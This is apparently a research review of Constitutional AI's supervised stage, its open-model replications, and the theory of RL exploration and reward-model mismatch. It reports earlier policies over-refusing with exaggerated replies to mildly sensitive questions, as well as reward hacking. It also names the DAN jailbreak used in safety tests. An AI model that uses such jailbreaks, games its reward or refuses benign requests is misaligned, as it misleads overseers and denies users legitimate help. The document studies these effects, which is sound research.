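| SL-CAI-3 | 548,493 | 819,085 | 33% |
| SL-CAI-4 | 731,324 | 1,001,916 | 27% |

The paper gives no automated scores for these models either. Comparing their scores would not have isolated the effect of better revisions, because each added round also means more training and a smaller share of helpful answers.

The later revisions also improve the training data less than their own scores suggest, because the earlier ones stay in the dataset. Let s₀ be the average score of the first answers and gₖ the gain from the k-th revision. The average score of the revised responses that SL-CAI-4 trains on is then

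s₀ + g₁ + ¾g₂ + ½g₃ + ¼g₄

In an average over the four revisions, the first revision's gain counts in full and the fourth's counts for a quarter. If the later gains are partly an artifact of the scorer, SL-CAI-1 might have been almost as harmless as SL-CAI-4 and more helpful. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

Even if revised responses are good on average, a model fine-tuned on them also learns from the bad ones. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52.9% of puzzles on the first try after fine-tuning on about 6,500 of its own revised solutions, and 63.0% after fine-tuning on about 5,900 that had passed a check for correctness. The check removed only a small share of the data, and Constitutional AI has no such filter. Bad examples may matter less for harmlessness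 than for arithmetic, since a model can learn to refuse from a noisy set of refusals, but a model that imitates its data faithfully will also reproduce some of the harmful revisions.

Bai and colleagues published one automated measurement that includes the SL-CAI model itself. They fine-tuned a language model to predict how crowdworkers would rate their own success, from 0 to 4, at getting a harmful response. They then used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 held-out red-team prompts at successive points in reinforcement learning. The RL-CAI runs start from the SL-CAI model, so their first point is a score for the supervised stage alone. Harmfulness fell progressively from there, so the supervised stage had left some harmfulness in the model's answers. The researchers warn that the absolute scores may be poorly calibrated, because crowdworkers differ in how they use the scale.

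## Replications on open models

Anthropic did not release the models from its study, but other researchers have repeated the method on open models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A few compared models trained with and without revised responses, which the original study did not do. Most of the replications are small, and several report results only for models that had also gone through a later training step.

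That later step is usually direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is:

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and σ(z) is 1/(1+e^(−z)). The constant β, often 0.1, controls how closely the trained model stays to the starting model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities for both.

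### The supervised stage alone

The most direct test is Hugging Face's 2024 tutorial, *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*. The team had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant with few guardrails, answer about 42,600 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, then criticize and revise each answer once. They used half of the results for the supervised stage and half for DPO. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained Mistral 7B on a mixture of revised responses and UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary helpful conversations.

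To test safety, they read the answers to ten red-team prompts from outside the training data. They asked each prompt plainly, with a safety instruction in front, and with a jailbreak that tells the model to play "DAN", a character who can "Do Anything Now". The scores count answers that avoided harmful content:

| Training | Plain | Safety instruction | DAN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised responses, supervised stage only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
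| Revised responses, supervised stage and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Baseline without revised responses, fine-tuning and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

A perfect score on ten prompts is weak evidence that a model rarely answers harmfully. A model that avoids harm with probability p on each prompt scores 10/10 with probability p¹⁰, which drops to 2.5% when p is 0.025^(1/10), or about 0.69. At the usual 95% level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that answers three prompts in ten harmfully. The tie between the first two rows is also weak evidence that those models are equally safe. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time gets a perfect score in 82% of such tests, and one that gives them 10% of the time gets it in 35%, so DPO could have cut harmful answers by a factor of five without changing the table.

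The gap between these models and the baseline is more believable. The results differed on five of the plain prompts, always in favor of the revised responses. If the models were equally safe, a split this one-sided in either direction would happen about 6% of the time. The other columns also favor the revised responses.

The way Hugging Face built the DPO pairs also made a tie likely. In each pair, the revised response was preferred and the first draft rejected, so DPO taught the model the same thing as the supervised stage. The tie is therefore poor evidence about RLAIF, which compares two answers from the SL-CAI model and so can correct faults that the supervised stage left behind.

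An independent course project tested the same ten prompts on a later version of the assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Before further training, the model avoided harm on 6 of the 10 plain prompts and on 2 of 10 with the DAN jailbreak. After a supervised stage on 3,000 of its own revised responses and 800 helpful conversations, it avoided harm on 9 of the plain prompts and all 10 with the jailbreak. After DPO, it avoided harm on all 10 in both cases. The supervised model's one miss was an answer about how people hack wifi, which the project's author could have labeled either way. The author first tried using Claude models as judges, but they kept passing answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

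Gallego (2023), in *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data*, used no DPO at all. Stable Beluga, an assistant built on Llama 2, answered 478 harmful requests and revised each answer once, and Gallego fine-tuned the same model on the revisions. In a second version, GPT-3.5 checked the revisions first and Gallego dropped the unsafe ones. GPT-3.5 also judged the final answers to new requests. The table gives the share it rated safe:

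| Model | Before training | With a safety system prompt | Trained on all revisions | Trained on filtered revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Beluga 7B | 16% | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| Stable Beluga 13B | 13% | 67% | 68% | 92% |
| Phi 1.5B, trained on the 7B model's revisions | 19% | not tested | 73% | 90% |

Fine-tuning on unfiltered revisions, as Constitutional AI does, made the models about as safe as instructing them to be safe. Filtering the revisions removed most of the remaining harm. Some of that extra gain may come from using GPT-3.5 as both filter and judge, since the judge would also miss any harmful revision that the filter missed. Only about 40 of the 520 prompts were left for testing, but the same pattern appeared in three models, so it is unlikely to be chance. Gallego did not add helpfulness data to the training mix or test helpfulness.

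*ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and used six Llama 2 and Vicuna models. In repeated cycles, GPT-3.5 flagged bad answers to red-team prompts, GPT-4 wrote principles to address the faults, and each model revised its flagged answers and trained on the revisions. In the main test, which was multiple choice, a model passed an item if it preferred the better of two supplied answers, which is easier than writing a safe answer itself.

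On Anthropic's red-team prompts, harmlessness rose from 62% to 78% for the pre-trained Llama 2 7B and from 79% to 93% for Vicuna 7B. The other four models gained 7 points or less, and the two that Meta had already trained with RLHF hardly changed. Helpfulness changed by at most two of 59 questions, too little to count as a gain or a loss.

Chen and colleagues also write that their Llama 2 7B scored higher overall than Meta's RLHF version, 81.4% against 78.3%. The 81.4% looks like a misprint, because the category scores behind it average about 69%. Apart from that figure, the model's highest overall score is 73.8%, which is below the RLHF version's.

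*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, though on GPT-4.1-mini, which is not an open model. The principles deliberately included demands that ordinary training does not cover, such as avoiding anthropocentrism. Supervised fine-tuning on only 1,664 revised responses to everyday requests raised the average conformance score from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers raised it to 1.70. However, the supervised run used a learning-rate multiplier of 2 and the DPO run used 0.1, so the DPO run may have changed the model too little.

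Fine-tuning on self-revised responses may have taught the models partly to sound compliant. When Bell and colleagues put the fine-tuned models back into their critique-and-revision procedure, the results were sometimes worse than with the ordinary model. They suspect the models had learned to mention the principles by name, which hid real violations from the self-evaluation step.

A personal blog post, *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, found almost no effect from DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. Its supervised step used six human-written helpful answers and no revised responses, so the post doesn't test the supervised stage of Constitutional AI. DPO then trained the model to prefer revisions to first drafts. The attack success rate, the share of red-team prompts that get a harmful answer, fell from 88.75% to 87.92%, a difference of two attacks in 240. The post gives the small amount of data as the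 likely reason.

For comparison, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had seven experts in Islamic thought write, edit or approve about 2,800 answers. In blind judgments, experts preferred the model fine-tuned on these answers 51.3% of the time and a baseline 14.4% of the time. Adding DPO on about 5,400 pairs gave a lead of only 28.0% to 20.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.166). Like Hugging Face's pairs, each of theirs contained a curated answer and a bad one. DPO probably adds little in such cases because the model has already trained on the curated answers.

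### Pipelines measured only at the end

In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang of Stanford followed the original order of steps more closely, using Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the pre-trained model to follow instructions with Alpaca-GPT4, a set of example answers from GPT-4. Zhang then had the model answer red-team prompts and revise its answers, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and Zhang ran DPO on 5,000 of these pairs.

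The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness fell from 6.05 to 5.46 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10. Both comparisons are between the assistant before it was trained on revised responses and the final DPO model. Zhang did not score the model after the supervised stage alone, so it is unclear how much of the 29-point drop in attack success came from that stage.

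Helpfulness on MT-Bench fell mostly on the follow-up question. First answers lost only 0.2 points, from 6.84 to 6.63, while answers to the follow-up lost a full point, from 5.28 to 4.28. The final model tended to end its answers with long runs of repeated sentences, which may explain the larger drop, because a first answer like that stays in the conversation when the second question arrives. Zhang suggests instead that helpfulness fell because the model declines some toxic questions, but this is unlikely because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, math and coding.

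In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) trained Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on revised responses in eight languages. The baseline, which had only general fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 31% of 600 held-out red-team prompts. After the supervised stage and DPO, the rate was 25% for a model trained on revisions written with critiques and 14% for one trained on revisions written without them. Bevan also trained versions with the supervised stage alone but doesn't report their harm rates, so the results don't show the effect of that stage by itself. The baseline also had no DPO, so part of the gain may come from DPO on general data.

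The advantage of skipping the critique conflicts with the original study, in which critiques improved the revisions of small models. Bevan suspects that poor data explains the difference, since the critiqued revisions contained more stray commentary. If so, the result is not evidence that critiques are generally unhelpful.

### Principles that miss the harm

Drawing a principle at random can leave the main harm in the revised response. In an example from the course project, a user asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. The assistant condemns theft but then describes a plan, with steps for avoiding cameras, creating a distraction and leaving quickly. The principle drawn is about misogyny. In its critique, the assistant finds no real bias but suggests that "distraction" might imply using a woman as a decoy. The revision still explains how to steal the phone, and fine-tuning on it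 would train the model to give that answer.

Repeated revision protects against drawing an irrelevant principle, but most replications, including those by Hugging Face, Zhang and the course project, used only one round. Suppose each round draws a principle at random, a quarter of the principles are irrelevant to a given prompt, and any relevant one removes the harm. One round then leaves 25% of the revisions harmful, while four rounds leave about 0.4%. If all four revisions go into training, as they probably did at Anthropic, about 8% of the examples are still harmful because the early revisions stay in the data.

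The course project tried to fix the problem by matching principles to prompts. The assistant listed up to three faults in its answer, such as "illegal" or "racist", and the procedure favored principles that mentioned them. It listed no faults for about 60% of the answers. A model trained without those examples avoided harm on only 5 of 10 prompts under the DAN jailbreak, compared with 10 of 10 for the model trained with random selection, but it was trained on about 1,200 revised responses instead of 3,000. Another model kept the unlabeled examples, with random principles for them, and did about as well as the random-selection model (9 of 10 under DAN). Matching showed no clear benefit, though a test with ten prompts could detect only a very large one.

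Bevan used a simpler method. The red-team prompts already had human labels for the type of harm, and Bevan inserted those labels into the critique and revision requests, so every request named a relevant harm. Bevan did not compare this with random principles.

A relevant principle doesn't help if the reviser fails to identify the harm. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* tested four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters after suppressing their refusals. The two based on Llama removed much of the harm from their answers. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify it, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 had a different fault, adding warnings while keeping the harmful content. The procedure that suppressed refusals may have caused some of these failures, since it also lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 74%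 to 54%, close to chance.

Hugging Face rewrote two principles so that the model would refuse with sarcasm, in the style of the chatbot Grok. In one failure from its data, a user asked whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The reviser mocked the user for wanting to steal but then recommended night, when fewer people are around.

The constitution as a whole matters for the same reason. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B twice with the same recipe of critique, revision and DPO, but with different constitutions. One constitution came from people's choices between answers to mostly ordinary requests, and its principles dealt largely with style. The other drew on the reasons people gave for such choices and on survey responses about how AI should behave. On 100 red-team prompts, the model trained with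 the first constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other model. Their scores on a general knowledge test were nearly equal.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, cut an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15 using a statistical method that groups related principles. The 15 principles improved safety measures and preserved general reasoning ability, so a short, well-chosen list can do at least as well as a long one.

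### Repeated sentences and stray commentary

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything in a revised response, including unintended quirks. Zhang's final model often ended an answer by thanking the user, wishing them a great day with a smiley, and then repeating variations of those sentences. Zhang attributed this to the supervised stage, where many revised responses contained strings of repeated emojis. In this explanation, the model learned to repeat itself at the end of an answer and began doing so with whole sentences.

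The explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by training on the same data without the emojis. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability that small models lack, but results from one 8-billion-parameter model can't establish that. Hugging Face reports no such loops with a 7-billion-parameter model, most likely because it used a better reviser. A fault in Zhang's training script could also have contributed to the loops, because a model that never learns to produce the end-of-answer marker will keep writing.

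Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to clean about 22,000 responses. The model removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings, under instructions never to make an answer more or less willing to help. Zhang cleaned the revised responses before fine-tuning and the answer pairs before DPO, so that any repetition left after the first stage would not carry over into the second.

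The follow-up reports only training curves. In the supervised stage, the loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers grew from 0.02 to 0.38, where an answer's reward is β log(π/π_ref). The share of pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher reward rose from 32% to 68%. The 32%, which Zhang describes as below chance, is probably an artifact. At the first step the model is identical to the starting model, so every reward is zero and no pair counts as correct.

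Stable curves are weak evidence that the loops are gone, because DPO computes its loss on existing answers and the loops appear when the model writes its own. Zhang also notes that the new curves match the healthy part of the curves from the first study, whose model did collapse. The follow-up includes code to measure repetition, attack success and MT-Bench scores, but Zhang had not yet run these tests.

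Other replications had milder versions of the problem. Hugging Face found that revisions could begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and added worked examples to the prompt to prevent this. Bevan translated the same examples into all eight languages and also filtered the results, but some commentary remained. Gallego's samples show that a model can learn to write such commentary from its training data. Asked how to commit insurance fraud, the fine-tuned Stable Beluga wrote that "the user" should be honest with their insurer and that it would be better to suggest other ways of paying. This reads like notes to someone revising a draft. GPT-3.5's safety filter would let such an answer through because it is harmless.

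### Why helpfulness rises in one study and falls in another

Three replications report MT-Bench scores, and they disagree about what revised responses do to helpfulness:

| | Hugging Face | Course project | *Constitution or Collapse?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the revisions | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama 3-8B after Alpaca-GPT4 |
| Model fine-tuned on them | Pre-trained Mistral 7B | The writer itself | The writer itself |
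| Helpful data in the supervised mixture | At least about 90% | 21% | None described |
| Score without revised responses | about 6.25 | 6.62 | 6.05 |
| After the supervised stage | about 6.38 | 5.58 | not measured |
| After DPO | no significant drop | 6.01 | 5.46 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the studies used different judges and baselines. Small differences also mean little, because scores for single questions typically vary by two or three points, which puts the standard error of an 80-question average near 0.3. Hugging Face's gain of 0.13 could easily be noise, although its staff report that the score kept rising as they added more revised responses. The course project's loss of 1.04 is too large to dismiss as noise.

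Hugging Face attributes its gain to the model that wrote the revisions, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It was a strong assistant for its size, and the pre-trained model could pick up some of its general skill from the revised responses. A model that trains on its own revisions has no better assistant to imitate. If the revisions are shorter, blander or more cautious than its usual answers, it can only get worse at ordinary tasks. In the course project, scores fell most in open-ended categories, by 1.75 points in humanities and 1.65 in roleplay, compared with 0.25 in both reasoning and coding. Each category has only ten questions, but one would expect this pattern from blander writing.

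A pre-trained model has almost no skill as an assistant, so fine-tuning it on nearly any reasonable examples improves it. Mistral AI had already trained Mistral-7B-Instruct as an assistant, and fine-tuning it on more examples can undo some of that training. *How2Everything* (2026) shows the same contrast in writing step-by-step instructions, a task unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning on example procedures changed the scores of three pre-trained models by between −0.3 and +1.2 points, but it lowered the scores of the corresponding instruction-tuned models by 1.2 to 8.2 points, and their answers became shorter.

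The helpful data may have caused some of the course project's loss. Training a model on its own unedited answers, sampled at temperature 1, has no systematic effect at first, because the gradient of log P_θ(y) is zero on average over answers y drawn from P_θ. Training on text from another source does have a systematic effect. The 800 UltraChat conversations came from another model, so they may have replaced some of Mistral-7B-Instruct's habits with weaker ones. Anthropic avoided this problem by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on helpful answers from its own best assistant. Training the course project's model on the 800 conversations alone would have shown how much harm they did.

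The cause of the recovery after DPO, from 5.58 to 6.01, is similarly unclear. The DPO data included both the pairs of first and revised answers and general preference pairs from a dataset called UltraFeedback. The general pairs are the more likely cause because they reward helpfulness directly.

The amount of helpful data probably matters most for avoiding a loss. Hugging Face kept all of UltraChat and varied how much of its revised dataset it added. It reports that the smallest addition, 15%, was about 32,000 examples, but the supervised half of the dataset has only 21,300 examples, and 15% of that is about 3,200. If Hugging Face used the common filtered version of UltraChat, which has about 200,000 conversations, revised responses made up less than 2% of the smallest mixture and no more than about 10% of any mixture. In the original study, revised responses made up 73% of the mixture, or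 40% if only final revisions are counted.

Training on a small share of revised responses may also teach less safety. Hugging Face's model avoided harm on 5 of the 10 DAN prompts, while the course project's model, trained on 79% revised responses, avoided it on all 10. The course project's model had other advantages, including starting from a model that already refused some requests, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

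*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives clearer evidence of what happens when models are fine-tuned only on refusals. Of the five models tested, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding harmless prompts with normal answers to the training data reduced this effect. Models trained on the best mixtures refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. With one 70/30 mixture, ALLaM's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 40% at step 50 to 20% at step 200, while it still refused more than 92% of harmful ones. Revised responses explain and redirect more than plain refusals do, so they should push a model toward blanket refusal more slowly.

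MT-Bench would largely miss this kind of damage, because hardly any of its questions involve sensitive subjects. A model could keep its score and still refuse to discuss medication doses or crime novels. One of the worked examples that Hugging Face gave its reviser teaches this caution. The user asks for ideas for pranking a boss, and the sample revision warns that pranks can hurt people and offers no ideas.

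## Why the starting model should matter to reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues intended the supervised stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning, whereas most of the replications treat it as a way to get a finished assistant. They expected it to reduce the need for exploration, which means finding good answers by trying different ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so if the model almost never explains a refusal, there are almost no explanations to reinforce. Less exploration should also make training shorter. The supervised stage also gives the researchers some control over how the model behaves when reinforcement learning begins. This could matter because a flat refusal and a careful explanation may both score well, and training may settle on whichever the model already gives more often.

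Bai and colleagues add a more tentative reason. They "suspect" that it helps to use the SL-CAI model both to write the comparison pairs and to start reinforcement learning. The policy (the model that reinforcement learning trains) then gives answers similar to those the preference model learned to score, at least early in training.

They tested none of these reasons, since every RL-CAI run started from an SL-CAI model. One remark in the paper suggests that the starting model may not matter much. Their earlier RLHF runs had started from context-distilled models, and they dropped that step because they "didn't see much benefit" from it compared with the much larger improvement from reinforcement learning. But context distillation mostly teaches an assistant's general manner, which reinforcement learning may find easily. Explained refusals may be rarer in a pre-trained model's answers, and so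 harder to find.

### Which data are on-policy

Constitutional AI uses several sets of model-written answers, and only some of them are on-policy:

| Data | Written by | Trains | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised responses | Helpful-only model | Pre-trained model, which becomes the SL-CAI model | No |
| Harmlessness comparisons | SL-CAI model | Preference model | Yes when reinforcement learning begins, less so as the policy changes |
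| Helpfulness comparisons | Earlier assistants | Preference model | No |
| Answers scored during reinforcement learning | Current policy | The policy itself | Yes |

Comparisons are "on-policy" when the answers being compared come from the policy that the preference model will score. These comparisons were only partly on-policy, because about 43% of the preference model's data consisted of human helpfulness comparisons, which involved answers from other models.

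In some replications, a model trained on its own revised answers. Even these answers are off-policy in the strict sense, because the model wrote them with a critique and a revision request in its context, and fine-tuning teaches it to give them in response to the question alone.

A team could get a matching preference model without a supervised stage by starting reinforcement learning from the helpful-only model and having that model write the pairs. The match at the first step would be the same, but nearly all of those pairs would contain two harmful answers, so the preference model would learn little about good ones.

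### Exploration with two kinds of answer

A small model makes the exploration argument precise. Suppose every answer to a harmful request is either good or bad, and the policy gives a good one with probability p. A single parameter θ, called a logit, sets this probability through p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). A good answer earns D more reward than a bad one, so the expected reward J is the reward of a bad answer plus pD. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), which gives the policy gradient:

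dJ/dθ = p(1−p)D

When good answers are rare, the gradient is close to zero, however large the reward gap. In gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, θ changes at exactly this rate. Since 1/(p(1−p)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ), the time needed to move from θ₀ to θ₁ is:

T = [ 2(θ₁ − θ₀) + (e^θ₁ − e^θ₀) − (e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₀)) ] / D

The table compares two starting models, with a target of 90% good answers. The starting probabilities are illustrative because Bai and colleagues did not publish these rates for the SL-CAI model or any alternative.

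| | Start at p = 0.01 | Start at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.0099D | 0.24D |
| Training time to reach 0.90 | 121/D | 15/D |
| Sampled pairs with one good and one bad answer, 2p(1−p) | 2% | 48% |
| KL divergence of the target from the start | 3.8 nats | 0.55 nats |

Training takes about eight times longer from the lower start, and 42% of that time goes into moving from 1% good answers to 2%.

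The preference model can learn the difference between good and bad responses only from mixed pairs, so their share matters. If these probabilities applied to the 182,831 pairs in the original study, the lower starting probability would yield about 3,600 mixed pairs and the higher one about 88,000.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the trained policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that starts at 0.40 needs to move much less to reach the target.

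Supervised fine-tuning avoids the slow beginning because someone supplies the good answers. Its objective is log p, whose gradient is 1−p, or 0.99 at the lower starting point of p = 0.01. With the same idealized steps, imitation raises p from 0.01 to 0.40 in 4.8 units of time, while reinforcement learning takes 107/D. If D is 1, meaning that the preference model gives the good answer a 73% chance of winning a comparison, imitation is 22 times faster. Beyond 0.40 its advantage shrinks, because reinforcement learning covers the remaining distance fairly quickly.

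The calculation assumes that all prompts share one p, that D is constant and correct, and that training follows the exact gradient with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also treats every answer as either good or bad. A real preference model scores a half-hearted warning above full compliance, so the policy can improve gradually without first producing an excellent answer. Sampling more answers also helps. With 64 answers per prompt, the lower start produces both good and bad answers for 47% of prompts, about the same as a single pair from the higher start. A weak starting model may therefore increase the computation needed without making training fail.

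### Theory for more than two answers

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved a version of the gradient result that holds for any number of answers. For each prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times s^(2/3), where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The constant depends on the length of the answer and on the network. If all the likely answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if the reward is low. In the two-answer model, s is about 0.10D at the lower start and 0.49D at the higher one.

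Razin and colleagues expect this problem when training tries to reverse an existing behavior. Teaching a helpful-only model to refuse is an example. They note that Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient for a whole batch, so prompts with little spread in reward still contribute little compared with the others.

Slow learning could also come from poor sampling, so Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs with little spread in reward, while supervised training reached the highest reward quickly. In a simplified linear setting, they proved that training time grows at least as fast as 1/s² for reinforcement learning but only as the logarithm of 1/s for supervised training, where s is the initial standard deviation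 of the reward. In their text experiments, a brief supervised phase fixed most of the problem, in some cases with only 1% of the inputs. These experiments used small models and no reward learned from human feedback, so the size of the effect in RLAIF is uncertain.

Other theory describes the starting model by its coverage, meaning how much probability it already gives to good answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. This is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the starting model to get a high-reward one. If we treat the 90% target as the best policy, the coefficient is 90 for the lower start and 2.25 for the higher.

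Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage sets a minimum running time for any algorithm that works by sampling from the model, unless a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the starting model. Methods that only sample from the current policy also need more reward data when coverage is poor, but methods that seek informative answers can avoid this extra need. Feedback in RLAIF is inexpensive, so the extra computation is probably the larger concern.

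Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a formula that nearly matches the two-answer result. If the base model answers correctly with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε with a number of reward queries proportional to 1/α + 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of 10%, that sum is 110 from the lower start (α = 0.01) and 12.5 from the higher (α = 0.4), a ratio of about nine.

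They also prove that when the base model is hardly better than random guessing on a prompt, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. This result probably doesn't carry over to refusals, because their setting has exactly one correct answer to each prompt. Thousands of differently worded refusals would be acceptable, and a pre-trained model will occasionally write one.

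Practical RLHF also seems to draw heavily on what the starting model can already do. In their April study, Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They noticed a similar pattern in earlier data on rejection sampling, which takes several answers from the starting model and keeps the best, so they raised the possibility that RLHF mostly concentrates a model on part of its existing behavior. If so, the starting model matters a great deal. A 90% chance of getting at least one good answer takes 230 samples if each has a 1% chance of being good, but only 5 if each has a 40% chance.

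### How the preference model loses accuracy

A preference model can make large errors on answers unlike those it learned from. In one test, Bai and colleagues wrote two replies to a question about American elections. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a Google search, while in the other it pretended to have done the search and gave subtly false information. Their preference models strongly preferred the false reply, and the researchers suspect this was because the models had learned only from model-written answers.

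Reinforcement learning changes the policy while the preference model stays fixed, so it routinely produces answers unfamiliar to the preference model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes the usual arrangement, in which the starting model writes all the comparison pairs. Training finds the preference model that best fits human choices *on those pairs*. Unless the preference model can represent human preferences perfectly, different parameters would fit better on a later policy's answers. The preference model typically matches the policy exactly only at the first step, and collecting more pairs from the starting model doesn't remove the error. Bai and colleagues likewise expected a shared model to help only early in training.

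A better start helps here because the policy has to change less. Once 90% of the policy's answers are good, 81% of its pairs contain two good answers, and the preference model has to pick the better one. Suppose again that the starting model wrote 182,831 pairs. About 18 of them contain two good answers if 1% of the model's answers are good, compared with about 29,000 if 40% are. A preference model trained on the first set could learn to recognize a refusal, but it would have almost no data on what makes one refusal better than another.

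Experiments support the view that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers is what matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models that didn't match the policy or its training prompts did well at picking the best of several finished answers but lagged when used for reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm Anthropic used.

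Harmlessness may be especially prone to this problem. In April, Bai and colleagues found that their policy's harmlessness scores had risen into the upper tail of the comparison data, where the preference model had seen few examples. Its helpfulness scores were still well within the range that the data covered well. Some earlier policies had learned to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy when a user expressed slight displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

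However, a policy can still get some benefit without a close match. In April, policies more than fifty times smaller than the models used to collect most of the comparisons still improved. Their training was less stable, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the mismatch.

### The KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting model. The training objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the start. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for this objective is the starting distribution with every answer reweighted by its reward:

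π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a strong penalty, the starting model therefore affects the final result as well as the speed of training. In the two-answer model, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of a good answer, p/(1−p), by at most e^(D/β). If the penalty lets a starting probability of 0.40 rise to at most 0.90, that limit is a factor of 13.5. Under the same penalty, a starting probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.12, however long the training lasts.

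Ackermann and colleagues point out that the penalty also protects the preference model's accuracy by keeping the policy near the answers that the preference model learned from. This works only if the starting model wrote those answers or writes similar ones. The harmlessness comparisons meet this condition because the SL-CAI model both wrote their answers and was the starting model for reinforcement learning.

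In Anthropic's runs, however, the penalty was probably too weak to have either effect. In April, Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the preference-model score. They write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary", and they kept the same settings for the Constitutional AI runs. With a penalty this weak, the two-answer model reaches practically 100% good answers from either starting point. Any advantage of the SL-CAI model must then have come from faster learning, more accurate rewards or the habits it started with.

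### Fresh comparisons instead of a better start

A team can also keep the preference model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues did this in April and called it "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. In a controlled test for helpfulness, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection, and another using an equally large set split evenly among the original collection, rejection sampling and the online models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixed set.

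*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a similar procedure for open models and also credits fresh data with reducing the mismatch. AI feedback makes the procedure easier to repeat because no one has to wait for human labels. *Constitutional AI* proposes this as future work, using new AI comparisons to keep the preference model in line with the policy.

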